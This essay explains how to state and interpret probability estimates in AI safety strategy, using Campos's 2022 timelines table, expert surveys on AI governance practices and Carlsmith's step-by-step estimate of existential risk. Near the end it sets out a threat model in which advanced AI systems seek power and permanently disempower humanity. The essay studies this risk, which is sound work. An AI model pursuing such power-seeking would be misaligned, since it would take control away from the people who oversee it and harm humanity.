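# Probability estimates on AI safety strategy recommendations: how to state them, read them and act on them

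## What a percentage beside a recommendation is

"Build the AI safety community in China (80%)" is one recommendation from a table in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c. He wrote it for people who work on AI safety strategy, meaning what researchers, funders, companies and governments should do to prevent very capable AI from causing a disaster. The table has one column for the case that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) arrives before 2030, and another for the case that it arrives later. Eight recommendations carry percentages, from 60% for avoiding publicity about AGI risk to 90% for general community building. The China recommendation is in the later column because Campos thought that the longer AGI takes, the more likely a Chinese company or the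 Chinese government is to build it, and in 2022 he saw no large safety community in the country.

Campos's 80% was his degree of belief in a claim, not a success rate measured across many safety communities. Someone deciding where to give money or spend a career needs to know that difference. His readers soon disagreed about which claim the 80% applied to.

### One example for the basic terms

Suppose a baker whose shop is next to a planned metro station thinks the station will probably open by the end of 2031, and gives this a probability of 70%. That 70% is her credence, meaning her degree of belief in a statement on a scale from 0 to 100%. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a university teaching page, describes this subjective interpretation, in which a probability is a rational agent's degree of belief, and others such as Karl Popper's, in which it is a physical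 disposition to produce outcomes of a certain kind. A coin may well have such a disposition, but nobody knows how to measure one for a metro project or for AI research, so a strategy writer can only offer a credence.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey came to the subjective reading because he doubted John Maynard Keynes's view that evidence logically supports a conclusion to some definite degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Ramsey objected in 1926 that he could not discern these logical relations and that other people disagreed about them. If he was right, two careful people can read the same evidence and arrive at 40% and 70% without either making an arithmetic mistake.

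A credence can be interpreted as the price a person considers fair for a bet. For a ticket that pays €100 if the station is open by the end of 2031 and nothing otherwise, the baker's 70% means that she considers €70 a fair price. She would gladly buy the ticket at €60 or sell it at €80. Her credence that the station will not be open by then has to be 30%, because if she paid €70 for a ticket on each outcome, she would spend €140 on a pair that always pays exactly €100. This interpretation requires that somebody be able to settle the bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, a bet on an unverifiable claim cannot elicit anyone's probability for it, and quite a lot of strategic advice is close to unverifiable.

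One station's outcome cannot show whether 70% was a good estimate, since she also gave it a 30% chance of staying shut. We would need a record of many forecasts to check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she rates at 70% should come true.

But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose five of ten building projects in the city finish on time. A neighbour who gave each project a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which projects will finish on time. If the baker gave 90% to the five that finished on time and 10% to the other five, she is less well calibrated, because all of her 90% events happened, but her forecasts were closer to the truth for every project. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers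 think calibration is a poor measure of belief for this reason. Scoring rules avoid the problem by grading each forecast individually.

Now the shop next door comes up for lease. If the station opens by the end of 2031, the lease will earn the baker €50,000; if it does not, she will lose €40,000. The expected value of signing is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

0.7 × €50,000 − 0.3 × €40,000 = €23,000

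If the possible loss were €150,000, the same sum would come to −€10,000, and the advice would reverse even though her credence had not changed. To decide whether to sign, she needs to consider the stakes as well as the percentage about the station.

So far she has a credence about one date. If she spreads her belief over all the dates on which the station might open, she has a timeline distribution:

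| Station opens | Her probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 15% | 50% |
| 2030 | 10% | 60% |
| 2031 | 10% | 70% |
| 2032–2035 | 10% | 80% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year by which she puts the odds at even, is 2029. Her 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2040, with a tenth of her probability before it and a tenth after. The mode comes before the median because a building project can run decades late but only months early. If she tells a friend "2028", the friend won't know that she gives half her probability to dates after 2029, and a one-in-ten chance that no train stops there before 2041.

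### Where the practice comes from

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff read many analyses and wanted to know, of each one, "How should I update my view in response to this?" Scientific papers help readers answer that question to some extent, through methods sections and open data. But many give little information about how confident their authors are in each claim, and some cite a whole book without a page number.

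He asks authors to open with a summary linked to the sections behind it and to mark which considerations matter most. For every major claim, he also wants them to say how confident they are and what support they have. Words like "likely" are enough for a side claim, but a probability is sometimes worth the effort, partly because readers interpret words like "plausible" differently. In the main text of a report on insomnia treatments, for example, he wrote that his list of about 70 systematic reviews was fairly complete. In a footnote, he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five reviews that were online before October 2015 and covered at least five randomised trials, a claim that a reader could check in about a week.

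The request about support is easier to forget, but Muehlhauser's own examples show why it matters. His colleague David Roodman first estimated the chance of an extreme solar storm at 0.33% per decade and later raised it to 0.70%, and both figures came from a statistical model. Muehlhauser based his probabilities that cows, chickens and other animals are conscious on his intuitions, and filled in a table of relevant factors afterwards. Both sets of estimates are percentages, so readers can tell that their support differs only because the writers said where the numbers came from.

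AI was among the subjects from the start. One example in the document gives the probability that transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, will arrive within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Open Philanthropy's staff thought hard about that figure because their case for funding work on AI risk depended on it. Another example is Muehlhauser's 70% interval of 10 to 120 years until high-level machine intelligence, which he labelled unstable and uncertain.

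Forum writers have a looser custom, the "epistemic status" note. *Epistemic status*, an explainer from August 2022, takes its definition from Urban Dictionary, which describes a short disclaimer at the top of a post saying how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the thesis and what tests it has passed. The examples range from a consultant's careful account of his sample (five projects, each with a different client) to "Divine revelation." Such notes can guard against information cascades. Suppose that B believes something only because A does. C sees two believers and joins them, and A and B then grow surer because C agrees. All three now hold the view on whatever grounds A had at the start. A note in which B admitted to following A would have stopped this early. *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (Raemon, 2018) proposed building the note into the forum LessWrong,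 and one commenter supported the idea on condition that writers choose from a list of confidence levels instead of typing their own text.

Forecasting tournaments are at the strict end of this tradition. The organisers fix a question's wording and closing date, entrants give probabilities, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. According to a commenter on simeon_c's post, the purpose of specifying a question and putting a number on it is to make a vague feeling tangible enough to discuss. The line about China gives a percentage, as a tournament entry would, but it has no closing date and nobody to judge the outcome.

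### Recent examples

In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander collected his probability estimates about AI in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. His modal scenario, the one he finds most likely, has AGI arriving in 2031, three years before his median. As with the baker's station, the late dates make the median later than the mode. He puts a quarter of his probability on the years after 2045, in part because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

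Later in the same post, Alexander nervously supports activism for a pause in AI development. He estimates that during a thirty-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. Together these come close to the 20% chance he gives to catastrophe from AI, but he still thinks a pause is probably worth having, partly because it might be much shorter. He also estimates that a really good alignment team (one working to get AI to pursue the goals people intend), with plenty of computing power and years to use it, makes catastrophe 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre team that its company treats as an afterthought. That figure is more useful to a funder than a bare 80%, because it is an estimate of how much the effort changes the risk.

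Research groups also publish tentative work. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) argues that anyone deciding when to spend resources should consider both how probable each AGI timeline is and how much good an effort would do if that timeline turned out to be the real one. The note leaves the probabilities aside and tries to estimate differences in the good done. It opens with a warning in words, that Forethought is "less confident in its methods and conclusions". *What timelines to act on*, a later post on the same choice, lists both the note and the 2022 table as relevant past work.

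### What authors hope for, and what they admit

The percentages simeon_c gave were meant to help readers assess how certain he was of each claim, even where the claim was hard to verify. He said the estimates had low resilience, meaning that he expected feedback and new information to change many of them. Alexander drew up his list after someone misread his views, so that he could point people to it. He linked a form where readers could enter their own numbers, and promised to think hard wherever the smart readers all disagreed with him. In both cases, the hope is that two people who would have agreed with "AGI may come fairly soon" find out that one of them means 10% and the other 50%.

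Sometimes readers do learn an author's probability, and it tells them less than they wanted to know. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) reluctantly gave a 3% to 10% probability of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years and 40% to 45% over the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075. By AGI he means something that reshapes the world the way humanity has, by working out how to work things out. He thought that publishing these numbers contributed to information cascades and obscured the useful part, his model of what AI research still lacks. A single probability also combines what he had thought about with what he had not. For example, the date of AGI depends on how many people will be doing original research in 15 years, and he had no idea how many that would be.

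After the scenario *AI 2027* appeared in 2025, TsviBT recorded a conversation with Abram Demski, who largely agreed with its picture of fast progress. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* grew out of that conversation. TsviBT understood Demski to put around 50% on fast, unbounded self-improvement by AI, so he could state their disagreement as a number. He was still unsatisfied, because he did not see how Demski had become so confident. They knew from the number where they differed but not why, much as he had complained two years before.

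Alexander suspects that his real probability of catastrophe is a few points above 20% if there is no pause and a few points below if there may be one. He rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed at a figure like 18%, and he admits he may be attached to 20% because it is socially convenient. He calls his percentages for the dangers of a long pause "fake numbers".

*Epistemic status* warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions whatever disclaimer appears at the top, especially when the author has some standing. It advises writers who are very unsure to say so again in the body of the text. *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* describes adopting such notes as a hack to publish half-baked ideas that would otherwise have stayed private, and still considers the practice honest and useful.

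A commenter on simeon_c's post broadly favoured such probabilities where they fit. He could tell that he disagreed with several in the table, but had trouble saying how because he wasn't sure he was reading them correctly. In reply, simeon_c wrote that he had hesitated between giving vague probabilities and giving none. He thought the vague ones gave readers a better idea of his confidence and let them disagree more productively, but also gave an air of seriousness, which was unfortunate where "the predictions are not actual predictions". He asked whether it would have been better to leave them out.

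## Saying what the number is a probability of

Campos wrote his 2022 post partly to answer Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who thought that the right actions are mostly the same whether AGI arrives sooner or later. Campos thought they differ if the arrival dates are more than a couple of years apart. To show why, he compared a scenario where AGI arrives before 2030 with one where it arrives later, choosing 2030 partly because it is easy to remember. For each scenario, he listed some claims about the world and his recommendations.

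| If AGI arrives | Type of entry | Entry | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Claim | An organisation that is already trying to build AGI will be the one to build it | 85% |
| | Claim | The best strategies will have more variance | 75% |
| | Claim | National government policy won't have strong positive effects | 70% |
| | Claim | A few companies will still dominate the supply of computing power | 60% |
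| | Recommendation | Promote a security mindset in the companies developing AI | 85% |
| | Recommendation | Aim outreach at highly motivated young people and senior researchers | 80% |
| | Recommendation | Beware of large-scale coordination efforts | 80% |
| | Recommendation | Focus on corporate governance | 75% |
| | Recommendation | Avoid publicising AGI risk among the general public | 60% |
| After 2030 | Claim | More companies will be in the race | 90% |
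| | Claim | China is more likely to lead | 85% |
| | Claim | Some governments will be in the race | 80% |
| | Recommendation | Focus on general community building | 90% |
| | Recommendation | Build the AI safety community in China | 80% |
| | Recommendation | Coordinate with national governments | 65% |

The claims are meant to support the recommendations. If AGI comes early, Campos expected one of fewer than 15 existing companies to build it, because large models depend on tricks that a company accumulates over years and a newcomer would not have time to catch up. Persuading researchers at those companies to take the risks seriously would then be worth a lot, while campaigns for new national laws would probably finish too late. He also thought a funder in a hurry should accept more risk, for example by backing good but not ideal founders instead of waiting two years for better ones. If AGI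 comes late, there will be more companies to persuade, and some governments will have joined in. A student who gets interested in AI safety today will also have had time to become useful.

The percentages are of different kinds. The 85% on the first line reads as the chance of an event, given that AGI arrives early. The 85% for China can't be read the same way, because Campos gave Chinese developers only a 35% chance of catching up with Western ones by 2035. It makes more sense as his confidence that China is more likely to lead if AGI arrives late than if it arrives early.

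Campos explained in his second note that each figure for the recommendations is the likelihood that a strategy is more promising, or more important, under one set of timelines than under the other. For example, he thought it 80% likely that building a safety community in China is more promising if AGI arrives after 2030 than if it arrives before. Someone who sees only the table will probably read the 80% as the probability that the work is a good idea, but he gave no figure for that.

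Some of the table's short labels also leave out part of the advice. Under "Beware of large-scale coordination efforts", Campos did not tell people to avoid such efforts. He told those whose plans depend on them to start building their coalitions now, so that they could begin carrying out the plan within the next few years. His advice against publicity applied only while governments knew little about AGI.

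### Which objections hold

One commenter was "quite confused about what probabilities here mean", especially when they were attached to instructions. Campos replied by pointing to his note, but his paraphrase changed its meaning. In the note he had compared how promising a strategy is in two scenarios, whereas in the reply he described a claim as "more likely to be true under these timelines than the other timelines".

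The commenter answered that prescriptive statements have no truth value, so they can't be more or less likely to be true. He was right about the entries in the table. "Build the AI safety community in China" is an instruction, like "close the window", and no discovery could show it to be false. Some philosophers think that "you should close the window" can be true, but even they would need to know the purpose of closing it. The problem is easy to fix, and Campos had already done so in his note by replacing the instruction with a statement about how promising a strategy is. Such a statement can be true or false, even if it is hard to check.

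The commenter also found it odd to be unsure which of two probabilities is larger. If Campos gives some claim a 60% chance if AGI arrives late and a 40% chance if it arrives early, he already knows that he considers it more likely in the late case, so he has no reason to add an 80%. This objection applies to the wording of the reply but not to the note. How much good a safety community in China would do in each scenario depends on things nobody knows, such as whether Chinese companies would hire its members or ignore them, so it is reasonable to be only 80% sure in which scenario it would do more good.

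His last point, which he thought was probably the most important, was that readers learn very little from the chance that a strategy is better under some condition. He wanted to know how much larger the expected returns to community building would be. Suppose two advisers both write "80%" beside the China recommendation. The first thinks the work would probably do 5% more good if AGI comes late, and the second thinks it would do ten times as much. A funder who trusts the first adviser can mostly ignore timelines, but one who trusts the second should think hard about them before spending anything.

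A reader also can't tell from the 80% whether the strategy is any good. A snow shovel is almost certainly more useful in January than in July, but that is no reason to buy one for someone in a fifth-floor flat.

Campos defended vague numbers as a better guide to his confidence than no numbers, and to some extent they are. A reader who has found the note learns that he was surer that general community building suits a late AGI (90%) than that work with national governments does (65%). But the reader can't use these figures to choose between the two strategies, because each figure is about whether a strategy suits a late AGI better than the same strategy suits another scenario. The numbers also didn't help the commenter say where he disagreed.

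Two other people in the same discussion avoided this problem. A commenter had brought up Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the nation that leads in AI will rule the world. Campos was about 60% sure that Putin was not thinking of AGI. Someone else was more than 90% sure, and explained that Putin had been encouraging schoolchildren to study science and had praised several other technologies in much the same way. Both percentages were about the same claim, which was either true or false when Putin spoke, so readers could see how far apart the two estimates were and which evidence might resolve the disagreement.

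### Six claims behind one recommendation

The China recommendation could be read as at least six different claims. This table compares them for an adviser with a specific programme in mind, in which a foundation gives $10 million between 2027 and 2030 to fund AI safety research posts at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The programme and all the figures in the table are invented.

| What the percentage could be about | The claim | Her credence |
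|---|---|---|
| The factual premise | If AGI arrives after 2030, a developer based in China will be the first to build it | 35% |
| Success if tried | At the end of 2032, at least 50 people whom the programme paid will be working full time on AI safety in China | 60% |
| More good than harm | The programme will do more good than harm, compared with keeping the money | 70% |
| Better than the alternatives | The programme will do more good than any of the seven other projects the foundation is considering, and more than keeping the money | 25% |
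| Better under one timeline | The programme will do more good if AGI arrives after 2030 than if it arrives earlier | 80% |
| Endorsement after more thought | After another month of research, she will still recommend the programme | 90% |

These numbers are consistent with each other, though they run from 25% to 90%, and she could honestly write any of them beside "Build the AI safety community in China".

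The 60% for success and the 70% for doing more good than harm are probabilities of different things. The programme might reach its target and still do harm, for instance if many of the people it trained went on to make AI more powerful. It might also miss the target and do a little good. Suppose she gives 50% to reaching the target and doing good, 10% to reaching it and doing harm, 20% to missing it and doing good, and 20% to missing it and doing harm. The first two add up to her 60%, and the first and third to her 70%. Missing the target and doing harm is plausible. Campos himself worried that AI safety might come to look like something that domineering Americans were trying to impose on China, and a clumsy programme could feed that suspicion.

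The 25% has to be lower than the 70%, because the programme can only be the best option if it also beats keeping the money. The foundation has nine options, including keeping the money, so if she could not tell them apart, she would give each about an 11% chance of being the best. At 25%, the China programme may well be her favourite, even though she thinks there is a 75% chance that another option is better. A reader who knows only that she gave her top recommendation 25% could easily think she was advising against it.

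Her recommendation can hold even if its premise is probably false. She gives a Chinese developer a 35% chance of building AGI first if it arrives late, and perhaps only 10% if it arrives early. That difference is one reason she puts 80% on the timeline comparison. She doesn't go higher because a few people in Beijing whom foreign researchers already know and trust might matter most if AGI came early and everyone was in a hurry.

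The 90% is her probability that she would still recommend the programme after another month of research. Suppose she recommends it as long as she thinks it more likely than not to do more good than harm. She gives a 90% chance that the research would leave her credence in that claim at 75%, so that she keeps the recommendation, and a 10% chance that it would lower her credence to 25%, so that she withdraws it. Her current credence should be the average of the two, 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%, because if she expected the research to make her more confident on average, she ought to be more confident already. A stubborn adviser could be 99% sure of still recommending a terrible programme in a month, so this percentage is a poor guide to whether the advice is good.

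The claim she should choose depends on who is asking. Someone who has been offered the job of running the programme wants to know its chance of success. The foundation needs to know how the programme compares with its other projects, and by how much, since it can't work out an expected value from a probability alone. Campos was writing about whether timelines should affect strategy, so the comparison between timelines made sense for him. But most readers of a list of recommendations want help choosing between them.

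The claims also differ in whether anyone will find out if they were right. Somebody can count the researchers in 2032, and the adviser can check in a month whether she has changed her mind. If AGI arrives after 2030, it will probably be clear who built it, although people may argue about whether it counts as AGI. But nobody will see what would have happened if the foundation had kept its money. For the other three claims, people can at best make a well-informed judgement afterwards.

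### Expert agreement is a different kind of percentage

AI governance papers also report figures such as "98% of experts agree that AI companies should do this". Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. The 51 who responded used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and outside audits of a model before its release. The least popular statement, that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models, still had an average rating slightly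 on the side of agreement.

The wording made it easy to agree. Respondents rated whether companies should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", and whether they should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Someone who would have halted development years ago and someone who can hardly imagine a dangerous model could both strongly agree with the second statement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, but they weren't very concerned. They wanted to find broadly supported practices that others could work out in detail, and agreement rates are well suited to finding them.

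But they also left out when companies should act, so one respondent may have been thinking of the next year or two and another of the time just before AGI. They didn't ask for reasons either, so when respondents were lukewarm about companies notifying each other, the researchers couldn't tell whether respondents thought it undesirable or just unworkable, which are doubts that belong on different lines of the adviser's table.

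An evaluator raised similar doubts in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), an independent review of the survey. The evaluator found it hard to treat agreement with an abstract statement as a sign of what would happen in practice, and thought safety-minded people might be over-represented among the respondents. Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged that their list of experts probably leaned towards people they knew.

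Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts something closer to a factual question, whether a measure would effectively reduce a risk. The survey covered 27 measures in four areas of risk, and 76 of the 303 experts invited took part. Depending on the area, 62% to 87% of respondents agreed that independent audits before a model's release would be effective, and 70% to 91% agreed about incident reporting. The researchers had told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent people oversaw it. Those assumptions rule out much of what usually goes wrong with a regulation. An expert could therefore agree that audits would work under those conditions and still think there was only a 5% chance that such audits would ever happen.

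An agreement rate shows how many panelists agree that a measure would work, but not how sure each of them is. This is one reason not to read 80% agreement as an 80% chance that the measure would work. Suppose eight of ten experts are 60% sure that it would work and the other two are 40% sure. The agreement rate is 80%, but the average credence is only 56%. If the eight were 95% sure and the other two 45%, the agreement rate would still be 80%, but the average credence would be 85%. If all ten were 60% sure, the agreement rate would be 100%, even though every expert gave the measure a 40% chance of failing.

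Where the experts got their opinions also matters. Suppose the measure has a 50% chance of working before we hear from 50 experts, each of whom gets such questions right 60% of the time. Of these, 40 say it would work and 10 say it wouldn't. If they all decided independently, each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. There are 30 more yeses than noes, so the odds in favour are 1.5³⁰ to 1, or about 190,000 to 1. But if the 40 all took their view from one paper, and the 10 took theirs from another that was just as reliable, there are only two independent opinions, one on each side, and the odds are even.

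So the same 80% agreement can go with a probability anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%. AI governance is a small field in which people read many of the same papers, so its experts are certainly not 50 independent judges.

Readers also have to compare an agreement rate with the others on its list. Among the 50 practices in the 2023 survey, 80% agreement would be below average.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, asked a question closer to an actual decision. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals". Researchers contacted 229 people in October and November 2022, shortly before Campos published his table, and 107 responded. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. The researchers' examples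 from global health include developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and building a safety community in China is about as specific. Asking about funding at least reminds people that money is limited, but the answers still describe feelings about a grant and don't give a probability that it would work.

Rethink Priorities shared the results in a separate folder, with a policy on how readers could pass them on. A team member later wrote that ChatGPT and other events had changed AI governance so much that the report might seem to have odd omissions, and that the team might run a follow-up in a year or two. The ratings are best treated as a record of what people in the field thought in late 2022.

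Later surveys have covered narrower subjects. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the same five-point scale for 98 statements about thresholds, which are points set in advance beyond which an AI system needs extra precautions. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part, between September and October 2024. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but they were divided over what role a threshold based on training compute should play. The researchers warned that they had never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the questions may have implied that they were. Respondents who agreed on how to set thresholds may therefore not have agreed that thresholds should be used.

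In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists each rated some of 105 research areas separately for importance and tractability (how feasible it is to make progress), instead of rating agreement. With two ratings, a reader can at least tell which areas experts consider unimportant and which they consider intractable.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest study to what a strategy writer needs, because its participants gave probabilities. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 kinds of AI risk, and could revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. For each risk, they spread their probability over five levels of harm by late 2030, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they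 adopt "pragmatic mitigations". The worst level, catastrophe, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Without the mitigations, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. With the mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five.

The drop from one scenario to the other is an estimate of how much it helps to act, which Campos's table did not give readers. But it covers a whole package of measures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how effective each measure would be, and they called for a study that does. They also cautioned that their averages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Even so, each figure is for a stated level of harm by a stated date, so a funder can dispute it in a way that isn't possible with "98% agree".

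### A test for an entry

Before putting a percentage beside a recommendation, a writer can check whether the sentence says who acts, what they do, what the alternative is, what should happen as a result and by when. This is the China recommendation with those five things filled in, using the adviser's invented programme:

| | In Campos's table and note | In the adviser's version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody in particular | A foundation |
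| Action | "Build the AI safety community in China" | Gives $10 million between 2027 and 2030 for research posts at universities in Beijing and Shanghai |
| Comparison | The same work if AGI arrives before 2030 | Keeps the money |
| Outcome | The work is "more promising" | At least 50 more people work full time on AI safety in China |
| Date | None | The end of 2032 |

A claim is clear enough to put a probability on if someone who could see everything that will happen, and everything that would have happened otherwise, could say whether it is true without asking the writer any questions. One claim that passes this test is "If the foundation pays for these posts, at least 50 more people will be working full time on AI safety in China at the end of 2032 than if it keeps the money."

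The adviser might give that claim 45%. This is lower than her 60% for success because some of the people the programme pays would have gone into AI safety anyway, and the comparison excludes them. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, she should also say what evidence she would accept instead, such as how many people entered the field from similar universities that got no money.

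An estimate that doesn't specify who would act can hide large differences between readers. Under "Coordinate with national governments", Campos suggested becoming a civil servant, a politician or a recognised expert in AGI governance. A 22-year-old graduate and a retired minister have very different chances in each of those jobs, but the table has the same 65% for both.

The date matters because advice can stop applying. Campos's advice against publicising AGI risk applied only while governments knew little about AGI. As Schuett and colleagues recount in their 2025 survey, 28 governments signed a declaration in 2023 on the urgent need to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. By then, the situation his 60% applied to probably no longer existed, but a later reader couldn't tell that from the table.

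Scott Alexander estimates that a really good alignment team makes catastrophe 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre one. His estimate does well on this test because it includes an actor, a comparison and an outcome, though it is missing a date, which is its main gap.

When a commenter told Campos that he was underrating governments, Campos replied with an almost complete question. He asked how likely it was that by 2030 a national government would spend more than a billion dollars in a single year on a collaboration with an AI company to accelerate AGI research. If the commenter's figure was above 50%, Campos said, he would lean towards putting a significant share of resources into national policy, at least in the UK and the US. The commenter replied that he was probably above 50% on "meaningful private-public collaboration" if AI came closer to substantial leaps in capability,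 which he thought unlikely by 2030. This answer left out the billion dollars and replaced the date with a condition. Campos then asked which specific event the commenter would expect to see.

If a writer can't yet fill in all five parts, it may be better to leave out the percentage. When Campos was unsure whether strategies that rely on making companies comply with standards and audits would work better before or after 2030, he gave no percentage and wrote that later timelines probably favour them, "but not very confidently".

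## Arriving at the number

The adviser gave her China programme a 60% chance of reaching its staffing target, and the foundation will want to know where that figure came from.

### Counting similar cases

She could start by finding out how often similar programmes reached similar targets. Forecasters call such a group of cases a reference class, and the share that succeeded its base rate. Suppose she finds 40 grants that paid universities to build up a new research field, and 18 of them met their staffing targets, so the base rate is 45%. Five of the 40 were in China, and four of those succeeded, or 80%. The Chinese grants are more like hers, but there are so few that one more failure would have lowered their rate to 60%. It makes sense to start from 45% and raise her estimate somewhat because of the Chinese results.

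Someone recommending a plan should choose the reference class before working out its success rate, or she may keep looking until she finds a class that supports her plan. She also has to search for programmes that failed, since foundations are more likely to write up the ones that worked.

For events that have never happened, even a large reference class may not help. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries to estimate the chance that a terrorist attack kills everyone. Researchers had listed over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, and the death tolls followed a clear pattern in which larger attacks were rarer. If the pattern continued up to the world's population, the chance of extinction in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. But the data covers death tolls across about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds another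 seven. A slight change in the pattern over that range could make the answer a thousand times smaller. Past deaths caused by AI would be an even worse guide, because they involve current systems and the worry is about future ones. Some critics go further and say AI risk has no reference class at all.

People with no reference class to rely on often choose a number that seems modest. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Being 99% sure there won't be one seems overconfident to him, so he says 5%. By trying to be modest, he gave an estimate about 700 times the scientific one, which is about 1 in 14,000.

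Even the form of the answer can change the estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. An author who has written 2% should therefore rewrite it as "1 in 50" and see if she still believes it.

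### Breaking the claim into steps

If no reference class fits the whole claim, the adviser can split it into steps and estimate each one. She might estimate an 80% chance that the universities accept the money, an 85% chance that they fill enough posts if they accept, and an 88% chance that enough of those people are still in the field at the end of 2032 if the posts are filled. Multiplying the three gives about 60%.

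The best-known example in AI safety comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the probability that by 2070, AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently take power away from humanity. He focused on what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

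| By 2070 | Credence, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
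| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The middle column matters most for doing this correctly. Carlsmith's 65% for a trillion dollars of damage is the credence he thinks he would have if he already knew that the first three statements were true. His credence that such damage will happen is closer to 14%. If the first three statements were true, companies would be building systems that are both tempting and hard to make safe, so he expects some of them would deploy one. He goes no higher than 65% because he expects smaller accidents to give people some warning first.

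He called the 5% "highly-unstable". When he used low and high estimates for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

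Carlsmith's report also has a version with only three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, again about 5% in total. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Readers can see from the steps, but not from the totals alone, where the two disagree. They are fairly close on the first step, whether anyone will be able to build the AI systems in question. They are furthest apart on the last, in which the misaligned systems that people deploy go on to disempower humanity.

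Soares suspected that even his 77% was too low, because he had not properly allowed for what he called the multi-stage fallacy. The worry is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give too small a number. One reason is that people are reluctant to write 99% for anything, so each extra step lowers the product. Six steps at 90% each come to 53%, and ten come to 35%. Another reason is that the conclusion may be true even if one of the steps is false. For example, a company might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted that his product was a lower bound for this reason, and would have added a percentage point or two.

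A subtler mistake is to estimate each step's probability without imagining that the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015, as titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had split the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination, and Silver's most likely error was treating the stages as unrelated.

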